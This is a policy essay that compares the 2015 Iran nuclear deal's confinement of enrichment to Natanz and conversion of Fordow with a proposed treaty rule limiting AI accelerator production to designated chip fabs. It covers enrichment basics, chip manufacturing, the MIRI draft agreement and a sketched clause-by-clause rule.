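# Confining Iranian Enrichment to Natanz and Converting Fordow: A Model for Designated AI Chip Fabs

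## How uranium is enriched and how AI chips are made

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran, six world powers and the European Union, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), allowed uranium enrichment at only one Iranian site, Natanz, and turned the buried plant at Fordow into a research centre where enrichment was banned. A similar rule for artificial intelligence (AI) chips would let a few declared factories make them and require every other advanced production line to make something else. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would go part of the way by halting AI chip production at any plant without tracking and monitoring. Whether the full rule would work for chips depends first on how enrichment plants and chip factories operate.

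### Enriching uranium

Natural uranium is about 99.3 percent uranium-238 and 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that reactors and bombs split to release energy. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors run on fuel at 3 to 5 percent, and nuclear weapons use uranium at about 90 percent. Ordinary chemical purification cannot separate the two isotopes because they react almost identically. Enrichment plants instead use the difference in their mass, which is 1.27 percent according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*.

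The plant needs uranium as a gas. Processors refine the ore to an oxide and combine it with fluorine to make uranium hexafluoride, a solid at room temperature that turns to gas when mildly heated. The gas goes into a centrifuge, a thin-walled cylinder spinning inside a vacuum casing at 50,000 to 70,000 revolutions a minute. The heavier molecules concentrate near the wall. A slow circulation inside the cylinder carries the gas richer in uranium-235 to one end and the poorer to the other, and fixed tubes draw off each stream.

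A single centrifuge enriches uranium only slightly and in small quantities. In an example from *Uranium Enrichment Plant Characteristics* (Whitaker 2019), a training manual for inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, the UN body that checked the 2015 deal), one centrifuge raises the uranium-235 concentration of natural uranium from 0.71 to 0.87 percent and handles about 1.7 kilograms a day. Engineers therefore pipe centrifuges together into a cascade. Centrifuges connected in parallel form a stage, and adding more of them increases throughput. Connecting stages in series raises the concentration, because each stage passes its enriched gas up to the next and sends its depleted gas back down. Whitaker's example cascade needs 11 stages and 7,896 centrifuges to make 80 kilograms a day of uranium enriched to just under 3 percent.

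The measure of all this effort is the separative work unit (SWU), which combines how much uranium a plant processes with how far it separates the isotopes. The calculation gives each kilogram of uranium a "value" that depends only on its fraction x of uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x / (1 − x)]

The separative work in a job is the value that comes out minus the value that went in:

SWU = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f)

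Here P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and p, w and f are their fractions of uranium-235. It takes 3.8 SWU to turn 5.98 kilograms of natural uranium into 1 kilogram enriched to 3 percent and 4.98 kilograms of waste at 0.25 percent.

Whitaker gives several rules of thumb for enrichment work. A kilogram of 3 percent fuel takes about 4 SWU, and a kilogram of 90 percent uranium takes about 200. The IAEA's yardstick for one weapon is a "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium, which contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Producing that much takes about 5,000 SWU. Fueling a large power reactor takes 100,000 to 150,000 SWU a year, so a plant just big enough to supply one reactor does enough work each year for 20 to 30 significant quantities.

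About two-thirds of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is done by the time it reaches reactor grade, so weapons material is closer to reactor fuel than the jump from 4 SWU to 200 per kilogram suggests. Making one kilogram at 90 percent takes roughly 200 kilograms of natural uranium and 200 SWU. Enriching that natural uranium to only 3 percent would take about 130 SWU and yield some 33 kilograms of fuel. The remaining enrichment takes less work because so little material is left to spin. By the World Nuclear Association's figures, a tonne of natural uranium shrinks to 120–130 kilograms at reactor grade and to 5.6 kilograms at weapons grade.

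The last third of the work doesn't need a new kind of machine either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Gas Centrifuge Technology* explains that the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactor fuel or for weapons, and that the two kinds of cascade differ in how the operator connects the centrifuges. Barzashka and Oelrich's *Enrichment Cascades* adds that the concentration an operator wants determines the number of stages, and the quantity determines how many centrifuges each stage needs.

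### Natanz, Fordow and breakout time

Natanz was Iran's main enrichment site. Its large underground plant, designed for about 50,000 centrifuges, began work in 2007. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2015), issued five months before the deal, listed 15,420 of Iran's first-generation IR-1 centrifuges there and 1,008 of the more advanced IR-2m. Only 9,156 of the IR-1s were receiving uranium. Iran tested newer models in a small pilot plant on the same site.

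Fordow was about a sixth of that size. Iran built it into a mountain near Qom, in secret until 2009. It had room for 2,976 centrifuges in 16 cascades. In February 2015 it held 2,710, all IR-1s, and four of the cascades, or about 700 machines, were enriching. Fordow was important because it was well protected. *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* (Chin and Lincy, 2017) describes it as fortified to withstand most airstrikes.

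Those four Fordow cascades also show how easily centrifuges can be switched between enrichment levels. Until January 2014 Iran fed them uranium already enriched up to 5 percent, and they produced 245.9 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched up to 20 percent. Under an interim accord, Iran then switched the feed to natural uranium and stopped interconnecting the cascades. Over the following year they produced 238.3 kilograms enriched up to 5 percent. Iran told the IAEA that the change was temporary.

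Because centrifuges are so adaptable, negotiators cared less about what a plant was making than about how fast it could make something else. Breakout time is how long a party that decides to break a limit would need to produce what the limit was meant to prevent. For Iran, this meant the time needed to produce enough enriched uranium for one nuclear weapon, not counting the work of building the weapon. *Parsing the Iran Deal* (Perkovich, Hibbs and colleagues, 2015) gives the US government's estimate as two to three months before the deal and twelve months under it.

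An estimate of how long a plant would take to produce enough uranium for a bomb depends on the plant's capacity in SWU per year, its existing uranium stock, and how much material a bomb needs. A stock of reactor-grade uranium shortens the time sharply, because most of the enrichment work has already been done. A single figure in months can hide disagreement about how much a bomb needs. Chin and Lincy allow about 4,000 SWU for a bomb, while Whitaker allows 5,000 for a significant quantity. On the lower figure, a plant starting from natural uranium would have enough a fifth sooner.

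For AI chips, the corresponding time would start when the owner of a forbidden production line decided to cheat and end when the owner had a meaningful number of working chips. Its length depends on the manufacturing steps.

### From design file to server

AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's Blackwell processors, are chips designed mainly to train and run AI models. Each begins as a design file that describes every layer of the circuit as a pattern of shapes. The designer usually sends this file to another company, which makes the chip. The largest such manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, sells no chips under its own name. In 2025 it made 12,682 different products for 534 customers.

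The manufacturer turns the file into a set of masks. Each mask is a plate that carries the pattern for one layer, written by an electron beam. WikiChip, a chip encyclopedia, compares it to a photographic negative. According to the textbook *Semiconductor Technology from A to Z*, a single mask exposes many thousands of wafers and repeats any flaw on every chip, so mask makers inspect each plate and repair defects one by one. Masks don't have to be made near the factory that uses them. Intel makes masks in California and Oregon for plants in Oregon, Arizona, Ireland and Israel (Intel 2026).

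The next step takes place at the fab, the factory that builds chips on silicon wafers. Its machines coat a wafer with light-sensitive material, project the first mask's pattern onto it, and then etch away or add material according to the pattern. They repeat this cycle with each remaining mask until the circuit is built. The lithography machine, which projects the patterns, steps across the wafer and prints the same pattern repeatedly. The same machine can print different patterns. *Stepper Reticle Layout vs Wafer Layout* (John, 2024), for example, describes university machines that an operator can program to use several masks in a single job.

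After the last layer, a dicing machine cuts the wafer into separate dies, and testing weeds out the bad ones. An AI accelerator also needs fast memory right beside the processor, because AI work moves so much data. Most accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that only three firms make it (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron). A step called advanced packaging joins the processor dies and the HBM stacks into one unit. In TSMC's version, CoWoS, they sit side by side on a shared layer of very fine wiring. Koopmanschap and Barten find no alternative to CoWoS at comparable scale. Finally, assemblers mount the accelerators in servers and ship them to data centres.

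These steps often happen far apart. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and TSMC produce the first Blackwell wafer made in the U.S* reported that TSMC's Fab 21, near Phoenix, Arizona, produced its first Blackwell wafer in October 2025, but the chips still had to go to Taiwan to be finished. Making an AI chip therefore involves several plants. A rule about designated fabs, which are declared fabs that an agreement names as permitted to make accelerators, would apply at the wafer stage. Masks, memory and packaging would have to be dealt with separately.

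### Phone chips and accelerators from one fab

A chipmaker sells its customers a manufacturing process, a particular way of building very small transistors and wires. TSMC gives its processes names such as N4 and N3, with lower numbers for newer generations. The same process can be used to make circuits with different functions. TSMC offers its N5, N4 and N3 families for both AI accelerators and the processors in expensive phones. According to its 2025 annual report, flagship phone processors and the newest accelerators both use its 2- and 3-nanometre generations.

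The clearest case is Fab 21, which was making modest numbers of the A16 Bionic, the processor in some of Apple's 2022 iPhones, before mass production officially began. Tom's Hardware's *Apple's mobile chips are now made in the U.S* describes this as unsurprising because TSMC needed a familiar chip to tune its tools. According to Apple (2025), which was then the fab's largest customer, mass production of Apple chips began in January 2025. Production of Blackwell chips followed that autumn in the same facility, which makes processors on TSMC's 4-nanometre process, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). If Tom's Hardware is right about the tuning, a phone chip helped prepare the fab that later made accelerators.

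Phone chips and AI accelerators also compete for the same capacity. The research firm SemiAnalysis forecasts that Nvidia will use more N3 wafers than Apple by the last quarter of 2027. But the two don't share every process. TSMC tunes some variants, such as N4X and N3X, for high-performance computing, and SemiAnalysis expects phone makers to skip a coming process called A16 (unrelated to Apple's chip of the same name). If this separation continued, some of the most advanced production lines might in effect become accelerator lines, and it would be easier to write a rule that sorted lines by product. However, SemiAnalysis expects phones and data centres to share the generation after A16, which TSMC is designing for both.

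It is also not always obvious which chips count as accelerators. Apple runs its AI service on servers built around Apple silicon, so a ban on making "AI accelerators" would need to define the term clearly enough to settle whether such chips are covered.

### Where the comparison starts

Enrichment plants and leading-edge fabs are both dual-use, expensive and few in number. The World Nuclear Association says enrichment is capital intensive and has few commercial suppliers. Fabs cost far more. Jon Peddie Research reports that TSMC added $100 billion to its Arizona plans for three more fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could build a covert fab for frontier AI chips today because it would have to be too large and complex. An agreement could therefore start with a list of fabs, much as the JCPOA started with Natanz and Fordow.

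Chips are easier to control than uranium in one respect, because a stockpile of phone processors can't be turned into AI accelerators. A chip's circuits can't be changed to a new design once it is made. Low-enriched uranium, by contrast, is already partway to weapons grade, and a centrifuge cascade can enrich it the rest of the way.

The production line itself is the harder problem. A centrifuge cannot enrich without uranium, and the deal kept uranium out of Fordow. But a barred line, meaning a leading-edge line outside the designated fabs, would keep its wafers, gases, lithography machines and trained staff, because it would need them all to make phone processors. To make accelerator dies instead, it would need a different set of masks, which could come from another country.

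## What the 2015 Iran deal required at Natanz and Fordow

Fordow raised the same difficulty as a production line barred from making AI chips, because Iran wanted to keep centrifuges there that could return to forbidden work. Iran and the E3/EU+3 (the deal's name for the six powers and the EU) agreed that some of the centrifuges could stay, with controls on what went into them. Paragraphs 5 and 6 of the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) set out the basic rule, and Annex I gives the details. The full deal is attached to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015). The site rules were to run for 15 years from Implementation Day, 16 January 2016.

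### Natanz as the only place to enrich

Paragraph 5 allowed Iran to enrich uranium and do enrichment research "exclusively in the Natanz Enrichment facility", and paragraph 72 of Annex I called Natanz the "sole location" for this work. Paragraph 31 also barred Iran from installing centrifuges and related infrastructure anywhere the deal did not specify, whatever their intended use. Installing them at a new plant would therefore have broken the deal even before any uranium arrived. Perkovich and colleagues accordingly read the deal as a 15-year ban on new enrichment plants.

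Paragraph 73 also required Iran to get approval from the Joint Commission, through which the parties oversaw the deal, before taking part in enrichment activities with another country or a foreign company.

In practice, Iran could bring uranium and centrifuges together only at Natanz, and it could test centrifuges with uranium only in the pilot plant there. The restriction on research was still looser than "sole location" suggests, because Iran could spin centrifuges without uranium at a research centre in Tehran and model new designs on computers at universities.

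The deal also limited Iran to 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges at Natanz, in at most 30 cascades, for ten years. That was about a third of the IR-1s installed there in early 2015. For 15 years, Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67 percent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium hexafluoride, or the equivalent in other chemical forms.

Iran moved the surplus machines to Hall B of the same underground plant, where the IAEA monitored them continuously. Iran could remove an IR-1 from storage only to replace a broken one, and only after the IAEA had confirmed the failure. Chin and Lincy put the number in storage at about 10,000 IR-1s and 1,000 IR-2ms, not counting the machines from Fordow, so the one permitted site held more than twice as many centrifuges in storage as in use.

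### Where a site begins and ends

Annex I never defines "site". Paragraph 5 of the main text refers to the Natanz "facility", paragraph 72 of the annex to the Natanz "enrichment site", and paragraph 71, on inspectors' access, to "relevant buildings at Natanz". These terms could mean different things. If Iran had built a third enrichment hall beside the two existing plants, it could have argued that the hall was on the permitted site, and an opponent could have replied that it was a new facility.

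This ambiguity hardly mattered for the first ten years, because paragraph 27 confined production to the "currently operating units" of the main plant and paragraph 40 confined uranium tests to the pilot plant. Both paragraphs specified particular rooms and machines. But the limit on production units was due to lapse after ten years, and the broader wording would have mattered more for the remaining five.

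The deal's terms for Fordow are similarly ambiguous. The main text bans nuclear material "at Fordow", while Annex I bans it at the Fordow Fuel Enrichment Plant. The Russian nuclear policy expert Anton Khlopkov (2025), in *The JCPOA and the Role of Scientists*, describes underground halls inside a two-mile security perimeter. If the plant means only those halls, the annex might have allowed Iran to keep uranium in a surface building within the perimeter, a short drive from the centrifuges. The annex also gives inspectors a special right of daily access to the plant, and this narrow reading would have shrunk the area that right covered.

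The parties to a chip agreement would have to decide early how much area each designation covers. Designating the whole of TSMC's Arizona site would let TSMC add permitted accelerator capacity by constructing more buildings there. If the parties designated only one building, inspectors would have a smaller area to watch, but the parties would have to revise the list whenever production moved.

### What Iran had to do at Fordow

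Paragraph 45 of Annex I barred Iran for 15 years from enriching uranium at Fordow, doing research related to enrichment there, or keeping any nuclear material at the site. The last ban is the broadest, since it applies even to uranium that is not being enriched.

Iran could keep 1,044 IR-1 centrifuges in one of Fordow's two wings, arranged in six cascades of 174. Annex I divides them into groups and sets different rules for each.

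| Centrifuges at Fordow | Number | Required treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Two cascades that had never held uranium gas | 348 | Modify to produce stable isotopes |
| Two other cascades | 348 | Keep spinning until the isotope cascades are ready, then stop |
| Two further cascades | 348 | Leave in place, not spinning |
| All remaining machines | About 1,670, from the February 2015 count | Move to storage at Natanz |

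Stable isotopes are forms of an element that do not decay radioactively. Some are used in medicine, industry and research. Because centrifuges sort by mass, they can separate isotopes of elements other than uranium. Iran was to separate stable isotopes at Fordow in partnership with Russia.

To convert the two isotope cascades at Fordow, Iran first had to disconnect them from the main header that fed uranium gas into them. It then had to move their uranium pipework, except for the line that maintained the vacuum, into monitored storage inside Fordow, close to the machines. The Russian-Iranian partnership would then install a new cascade layout suited to other elements.

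Annex I required cascades that had never held uranium gas, and clean equipment also avoided contaminating the isotopes. Russia's nuclear fuel company TVEL suspended the project after Iran resumed enrichment at Fordow. TVEL said that traces of uranium hexafluoride in the air and equipment would make the isotopes unfit for medical use, according to *Russia suspends Fordow project in Iran* from World Nuclear News. Enrichment and isotope production therefore could not continue in the same room.

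The other four cascades had 696 machines, and Iran had to remove only the pipework for connecting cascades so that one could enrich the output of another. Paragraph 6 of the main text describes all four as idle, but Annex I let two spin until the isotope cascades were ready, without setting a date for that. Iran could also use machines from the four as spares for the isotope cascades.

Iran had to remove far more from the second wing: the centrifuges, uranium pipework, frequency inverters, stations for feeding in and withdrawing gas, electrical cabling, control cabinets, vacuum pumps, and even the blocks on which the centrifuges stood. It also had to remove two cascades from the first wing, but the list of equipment to be removed there doesn't mention the mounting blocks. Iran would have had to re-equip the second wing almost from bare floor to use it again, while the first wing would still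 have had six cascades ready or partly ready.

Inspectors could visit Fordow daily on request to check that the isotope cascades were making isotopes and that nobody had brought in undeclared nuclear material. Years of enrichment had left uranium residue in the plant, so the IAEA was to establish a baseline of what remained. Without one, inspectors who found uranium at Fordow could not easily have told whether it was old or new.

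Iran had more freedom over the rest of the new research centre. It had to tell the Joint Commission in advance about specific projects at Fordow, but it did not need approval. The parties kept a veto over some plans elsewhere, such as the final design of the rebuilt reactor at Arak, which the commission had to approve. The plans for Fordow included accelerator-based nuclear physics and astrophysics. Iran would request proposals from other countries and host a workshop to review them, aiming to start joint projects "within a few years".

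The deal also limited Iran's use of gas centrifuges to make stable isotopes. For 15 years, Iran could do this only at Fordow and with no more than 348 centrifuges, so it could not open a centrifuge hall elsewhere and call it an isotope plant.

### How closure became conversion

The idea of confining enrichment to Natanz predates the idea of converting Fordow. In July 2011 Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, publicly proposed a step-by-step plan. In the first step, according to the Arms Control Association's *Official Proposals on the Iranian Nuclear Issue, 2003-2013*, Iran would limit enrichment to Natanz and install no more centrifuges, and the six powers would suspend some UN sanctions. Iran welcomed the plan in public and US officials promised to study it, but no agreement followed. Iran would have been giving up a plant it had not yet used, since Fordow did not start operating until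 that December.

By the spring of 2012 Fordow was enriching uranium to 20 percent, and the six powers asked Iran to shut it down. Tehran Bureau (2012) reported that their main concern was that an attack might not destroy it. Khlopkov puts the halls 80 metres underground, with anti-aircraft batteries around the site. Estimates of what the plant could produce by itself vary. The Washington Institute describes it as sized to produce enough weapons-grade uranium to support weapons production within a year, while Khlopkov cites estimates of one to four years for a single bomb.

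Iran's first recorded objections were that the P5+1 proposal offered too little in return. Iran would have closed Fordow, stopped enriching uranium to 20 percent and shipped out its stock of that uranium in exchange for reactor fuel, help with nuclear safety and spare parts for civilian aircraft. According to Arms Control Today's *P5+1 Revises Proposal Ahead of New Talks*, Iranian officials complained that the package included neither sanctions relief nor recognition of a right to enrich. Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian negotiator, called it "peanuts for diamonds" in Al-Monitor's *Closing Iran's Nuclear File* (2013).

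Even a better offer might not have persuaded Iran to close Fordow. By February 2013, Tehran was calling closure out of the question, The Moscow Times (2013) reported. Khlopkov argues that Iran had invested too much in the plant to accept losing it completely. The Washington Institute suspects that Iran wanted at least the option of a protected place to support weapons production. Both explanations could be true, and either would have made Iran resist closure.

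The six powers softened their demand that year. They now asked Iran to suspend operations at Fordow, which would allow them to restart later, and offered some sanctions relief. Iran offered to freeze centrifuge installation there. Singh (2013), in *Is Iran Out-Negotiating the Obama Administration?*, objected that Washington was giving more relief for fewer concessions and seemed to be negotiating with itself.

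Brookings' *Former U.S. Official Makes the Case for a Good Nuclear Deal* summarises the views of Robert Einhorn, a former US negotiator. His ideal outcome included dismantling Fordow and permanently banning enrichment in Iran, a demand that Washington took up again in 2025. But he distinguished this ideal from what was possible, and in a 2014 paper he proposed turning Fordow into a research and development facility. "Fordo is hard," he told Al-Monitor (2014), though he thought Iran's total enrichment capacity would be a harder issue.

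According to Khlopkov, Western governments also rejected making Fordow a research-only site if Iran could test and develop advanced centrifuges there. They wanted no uranium enrichment of any kind at Fordow, while Iran wanted a working plant with centrifuges in it, so the parties needed a use for centrifuges that did not involve uranium.

Khlopkov traces the plan for Fordow to a Russian plant in Zelenogorsk, Siberia, which has enriched uranium with centrifuges on an industrial scale since 1964 and has also produced stable isotopes since 1971. His is a Russian account that credits a Russian precedent, and he gave it ten years after the deal, but reporting from the time is consistent with it. In March 2015, Western officials told the Associated Press that centrifuges at Fordow might process zinc, xenon or germanium instead of uranium. The Zelenogorsk plant handles all three elements.

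The officials described a trade in which Iran would run several hundred centrifuges at Fordow and, in return, accept tighter limits at Natanz and on research. One official mentioned 480 machines. The final deal let Iran use 348 for isotopes but keep more than twice the official's figure installed. A senior US official told AP that the goal from the beginning of the talks had been to have Fordow "converted so it's not being used to enrich uranium". This may be true of the talks that began in late 2013, but in 2012 the six powers had asked Iran to close the site.

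Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, joined the talks in February 2015 to settle the technical questions with the US energy secretary, Ernest Moniz. He described the process that August in an Iranian newspaper interview, which MEMRI, a group that translates Middle Eastern media, published in English. When the number of centrifuges at Fordow came up, he said, he had the president's brother ask Tehran how many it wanted. Salehi was defending the deal to an Iranian audience, and the interview doesn't include Tehran's answer. His account still suggests that the number was partly a political choice, since engineers planning an isotope plant would not have needed to ask the president's office.

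### Four devices that a chip agreement could borrow

The parties to the 2015 deal wrote that its provisions "should not be considered as setting precedents for any other state". A chip agreement could still borrow the design. It could also adopt only some parts, because the site rules combine four measures that work in different ways.

Naming a single permitted site makes a violation easy to define. Any uranium enrichment Iran carried out outside Natanz would have broken the deal, whatever the amount or purpose. A similar rule would be harder to apply to chips, because a production line barred from making AI chips would still make other advanced processors every day, and inspectors would have to determine which kind it was making.

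Because the deal banned uranium at Fordow, inspectors could check for uranium instead of having to determine what the cascades were for. This kind of ban works only when the permitted activity doesn't need the banned material, as with isotope production at Fordow. A fab line barred from making AI accelerators would still need wafers and gases to make other chips, so the nearest equivalent would be a ban on accelerator mask sets.

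The new permitted use at Fordow gave Iran something to keep and gave Russia a reason to have its own specialists working there. The Security Council also exempted the modification of the two cascades from its sanctions, and the exemption would stay in force if the sanctions returned. The owner of a chip line barred from making AI accelerators would need much less help of this kind, because phone and computer processors already have buyers. But accelerators might be more profitable, which would give the owner a lasting reason to want to make them again.

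Leaving equipment in place made the other terms acceptable to Iran, but critics attacked this concession before the deal was signed. David Albright of the Institute for Science and International Security argued that keeping a few hundred centrifuges at Fordow would preserve the infrastructure and give Iran a head start if it decided to enrich again, though he told AP that the same number would not be a huge threat anywhere else. "Every machine counts," said Olli Heinonen, a former IAEA deputy director general, when asked about the extra machines.

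The numbers partly support both sides. If Iran had put uranium back into all 1,044 machines, it would have added about a fifth to the capacity allowed at Natanz. That is a small gain for a country trying to enrich quickly, but the added capacity would have been under a mountain. Still, Iran had to remove about 60 percent of the centrifuges at Fordow in early 2015, whereas the owner of a barred line would keep all of its lithography machines.

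## The case for confining AI chip production to designated fabs

A production line barred from making AI chips would keep all its machines, so confining production to designated fabs would remove very little capacity. The better argument for the rule is that it would make cheating easier to define. Nobody seems to have published a proposal that applies the Natanz and Fordow rule to fabs, so anyone making the case has to draw on the Iran deal and on AI proposals that include only part of the idea.

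### What a location rule would settle

The same accelerator can run a hospital's chatbot or help train a model that an agreement forbids, and nothing about the chip shows which use its maker intended. If an agreement banned production for dangerous purposes, the parties could argue about purposes indefinitely. Under a location rule, they would only have to determine whether a die is an accelerator and whether a designated fab made it. A single accelerator wafer on a barred line would be a breach, whoever ordered it, just as any enrichment outside Natanz would have been.

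Under the rule, the chips themselves could also serve as evidence. If designated fabs recorded the identity of every accelerator die, an inspector who found an unrecorded one in a data centre would know something was wrong, even without knowing which fab had made it. The records would have to start on a fixed date and allow for the many older chips; Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Advocates of chip tracking would keep similar records without limiting where chips are made.

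A second advantage is that inspectors could concentrate on a few places. They would need a full account of wafers started, good dies produced and scrap only at the designated fabs, since at a barred line they would just be looking for accelerators. They would still have to visit the barred lines, which could easily outnumber the designated fabs, but each would take less work to inspect.

A site rule would also let ordinary chip production continue. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* estimates that the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12 percent of the world's 3- to 5-nanometre wafers in 2025. Most of the rest went into phones, PCs and networking equipment. Closing every leading-edge line to stop accelerator production would have stopped those products too. The designated fabs would still make accelerators, so the rule should be acceptable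 to governments that want AI for medicine or business.

Finally, limiting production to particular buildings would roughly cap output, because fabs take a long time to expand. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, report that TSMC lacks the cleanroom space to meet demand for its 3-nanometre process and will remain short for about two years. TSMC finished the structure of its second Arizona fab in 2025 but does not expect volume production there until the second half of 2027, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). Other parties would therefore have plenty of warning of a new building.

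A barred line could switch products with much less warning, since it already has the cleanroom and the machines. Chiam and colleagues estimate that TSMC could make about 100,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin processors by diverting 5 percent of the 3-nanometre wafers it had planned for smartphones in 2026. Diverting 25 percent would yield about 700,000. These figures assume that enough memory and packaging, which are also scarce, would be available for the extra dies. A workable site rule would have to cover memory production and packaging as well as the fab.

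### Article VI of the MIRI draft

The closest existing text is Article VI of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban large AI training runs until developers can make superintelligence safe. The two countries would be the first members of an Executive Council, and a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections. Chip controls would help enforce the training limits, because a country with unmonitored chips could secretly train a banned model.

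Paragraph 1 of the article requires the technical body to monitor every plant "producing or potentially producing AI chips". Monitoring starts at fabrication, covers the processor dies and the HBM, and continues through testing, packaging, assembly and sale until the finished chips are in a declared data centre. Under paragraph 2, a plant must stop making AI chips if tracking there is not feasible or not in place, and it may restart once the technical body accepts its arrangements. Under paragraph 3, the technical body oversees a plant's closure or change of use and, if satisfied, stops monitoring it.

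Paragraph 7 lets the Executive Council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. The limit would leave room to replace ageing chips and expand modestly, but not to build up a stock that a country could use after leaving the agreement. Under other paragraphs, parties could generally sell AI chips to one another, but selling the equipment for making them would need the consent of every council member.

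Under Article VI, the number of accelerator fabs would grow with each approval by the technical body. If Intel wanted to switch a line from laptop processors to accelerators, the body would check the tracking arrangements and could then let production begin. Under a list of designated fabs, the line would stay barred, however good its tracking was, unless the parties agreed to add it. The council could hold down total output by setting the annual limit in paragraph 7, but it does not have to set one, and a limit would not control where the chips were made.

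After conversion, inspectors were to have daily access to Fordow for 15 years, whereas paragraph 3 of the MIRI draft would end monitoring of a fab once the technical body was satisfied with the change of use. That seems too early for a fab that has switched to phone processors but still has all its lithography machines. Paragraph 1 might bring such a fab back under monitoring as a "potential" producer, but the draft leaves the definition of that term to an unwritten annex.

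Scher and colleagues apply a site rule to data centres. Article V would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (an Nvidia accelerator from 2022) to be in a declared facility, and the technical body could order a country to consolidate its chips into fewer places. They probably saw less need to confine production because it is already concentrated. They put TSMC's share of the most advanced AI logic chips at around 90 percent and say that probably only two or three plants support the 5-nanometre processes used to make most of them. On those figures, a list of designated fabs would at first mostly record where the chips are already made, but it would matter more as companies opened new fabs.

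Other published proposals are further from a site rule. Koopmanschap and Barten surveyed eight and marked two as capping chip production, three as inspecting fabs, and none as doing both. They probably undercount inspection, because they list the MIRI draft under caps but not inspections, even though its Article VI provides for monitoring inside chip plants. Six of the eight would track chip production. The survey has no category for naming the fabs that may make AI chips.

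Two of the documents on inspection are partly useful. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using inspectors, cameras and employee interviews to check a fab's claimed capacity and look for unauthorised production. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes inspections to confirm that a fab makes only authorised chip designs, or no more than a maximum number of chips. A production line barred from making AI chips would need a check on designs, although the proposal does not first divide fabs into permitted and barred ones.

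### The rule written for fabs

An agreement that adapted the site rules of the 2015 deal to chips might read like this:

1. Each party shall make AI accelerator dies only in the buildings that Annex A names. Making them anywhere else breaches this agreement, whatever the quantity or purpose.
2. Each party shall declare every other line on its territory that runs a 7-nanometre-class process or better. These are barred lines. A new line counts as barred from the day it opens, unless all parties agree to add it to Annex A.
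3. Mask makers shall deliver accelerator mask sets only to designated fabs. No party shall allow such a mask set, or a wafer carrying accelerator dies, at the site of a barred line.
4. The owner of a barred line may keep and renew its equipment and may make any other chip without permission. The owner shall tell inspectors about each new mask set before using it.
5. Packaging plants shall join HBM only to dies that arrive with a record from a designated fab.
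6. Designated fabs shall together start no more than an agreed number of accelerator wafers each month.
7. Inspectors may stay at designated fabs continuously and may enter a barred line at one day's notice.
8. These rules last for 15 years.

The first clause serves the same purpose as the Natanz rule, and the ban on accelerator masks corresponds to the ban on uranium at Fordow. The fourth clause combines the other two measures, permitting a new use and leaving equipment in place. Unlike the 2015 deal, this text would not require anyone to remove equipment, and it would allow anyone to build a new fab but bar that fab from making accelerators.

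The packaging clause would catch dies that slipped past the fab inspectors. Epoch AI estimates that a fab makes the processor dies about 16 weeks before an accelerator ships, and that packaging happens about eight weeks before shipment. A cheat would therefore have to get through a second checkpoint about two months after the first. As a side effect, makers of networking chips that use HBM would have to move those chips to designated fabs or get an exemption.

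Even the word "make" would need a careful definition. Chiam and colleagues report that TSMC is moving some process layers to other fabs to free up 3-nanometre capacity, so one wafer may pass through two plants before its circuits are complete. Under the text above, a barred line could not process any of an accelerator's layers. TSMC would lose some output, but allowing the practice would put half-finished accelerators in plants where inspectors were supposed to find none.

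Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, though they think inspectors could recognise today's AI chips by their large HBM capacity and specialised circuits for matrix multiplication. The problem is worse for a site rule than for their draft, because a chip that falls just outside the definition could come from any fab in the world.

### Today's fabs on the list

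According to TSMC's *Fab Capacity*, the company and its subsidiaries run 16 fabs, nine of which use large 12-inch wafers. Most of the 16 make older kinds of chips. The leading-edge lines are at a handful of sites, and only a few other companies have or are trying to build comparable lines. The table shows one way to divide them, assuming the United States and China would each insist on at least one designated fab at home.

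| Fab | Process | Position in late 2026 | Possible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Fab 18, Tainan | 5 and 3 nm | TSMC's main 3 nm base | Designated |
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | 4 nm | Volume production since late 2024 | Designated |
| SMIC, Shanghai | 7 nm class | Makes Huawei's AI chips | Designated |
| TSMC Fabs 20 and 22, Hsinchu and Kaohsiung | 2 nm | In production | Barred |
| Intel, Arizona | 18A, Intel's rival to 2 nm | Makes laptop and server processors | Barred |
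| Samsung, South Korea and Texas | 3 and 2 nm | Has won orders for Tesla's AI chips | Depends on the definition |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | 3 nm | Production due in the second half of 2027 | Barred on opening |
| TSMC Kumamoto, second fab | 3 nm | Production due in 2028 | Barred on opening |
| Rapidus, Hokkaido | 2 nm | Start-up that planned mass production for 2027 | Barred on opening |

Whether three designated fabs would be enough depends heavily on the year. Epoch AI puts the supply of 3- to 5-nanometre wafers for chips shipped in 2025 at 3.2 to 3.5 million. The four big AI designers received 12 percent of these, or 32,000 to 35,000 wafers a month. That is about a fifth of the 160,000 to 175,000 a month that TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) gives for TSMC's 3-nanometre process in the second quarter of 2026. In 2025, then, the parties could have confined production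 of these companies' accelerators to part of one large complex with little disruption.

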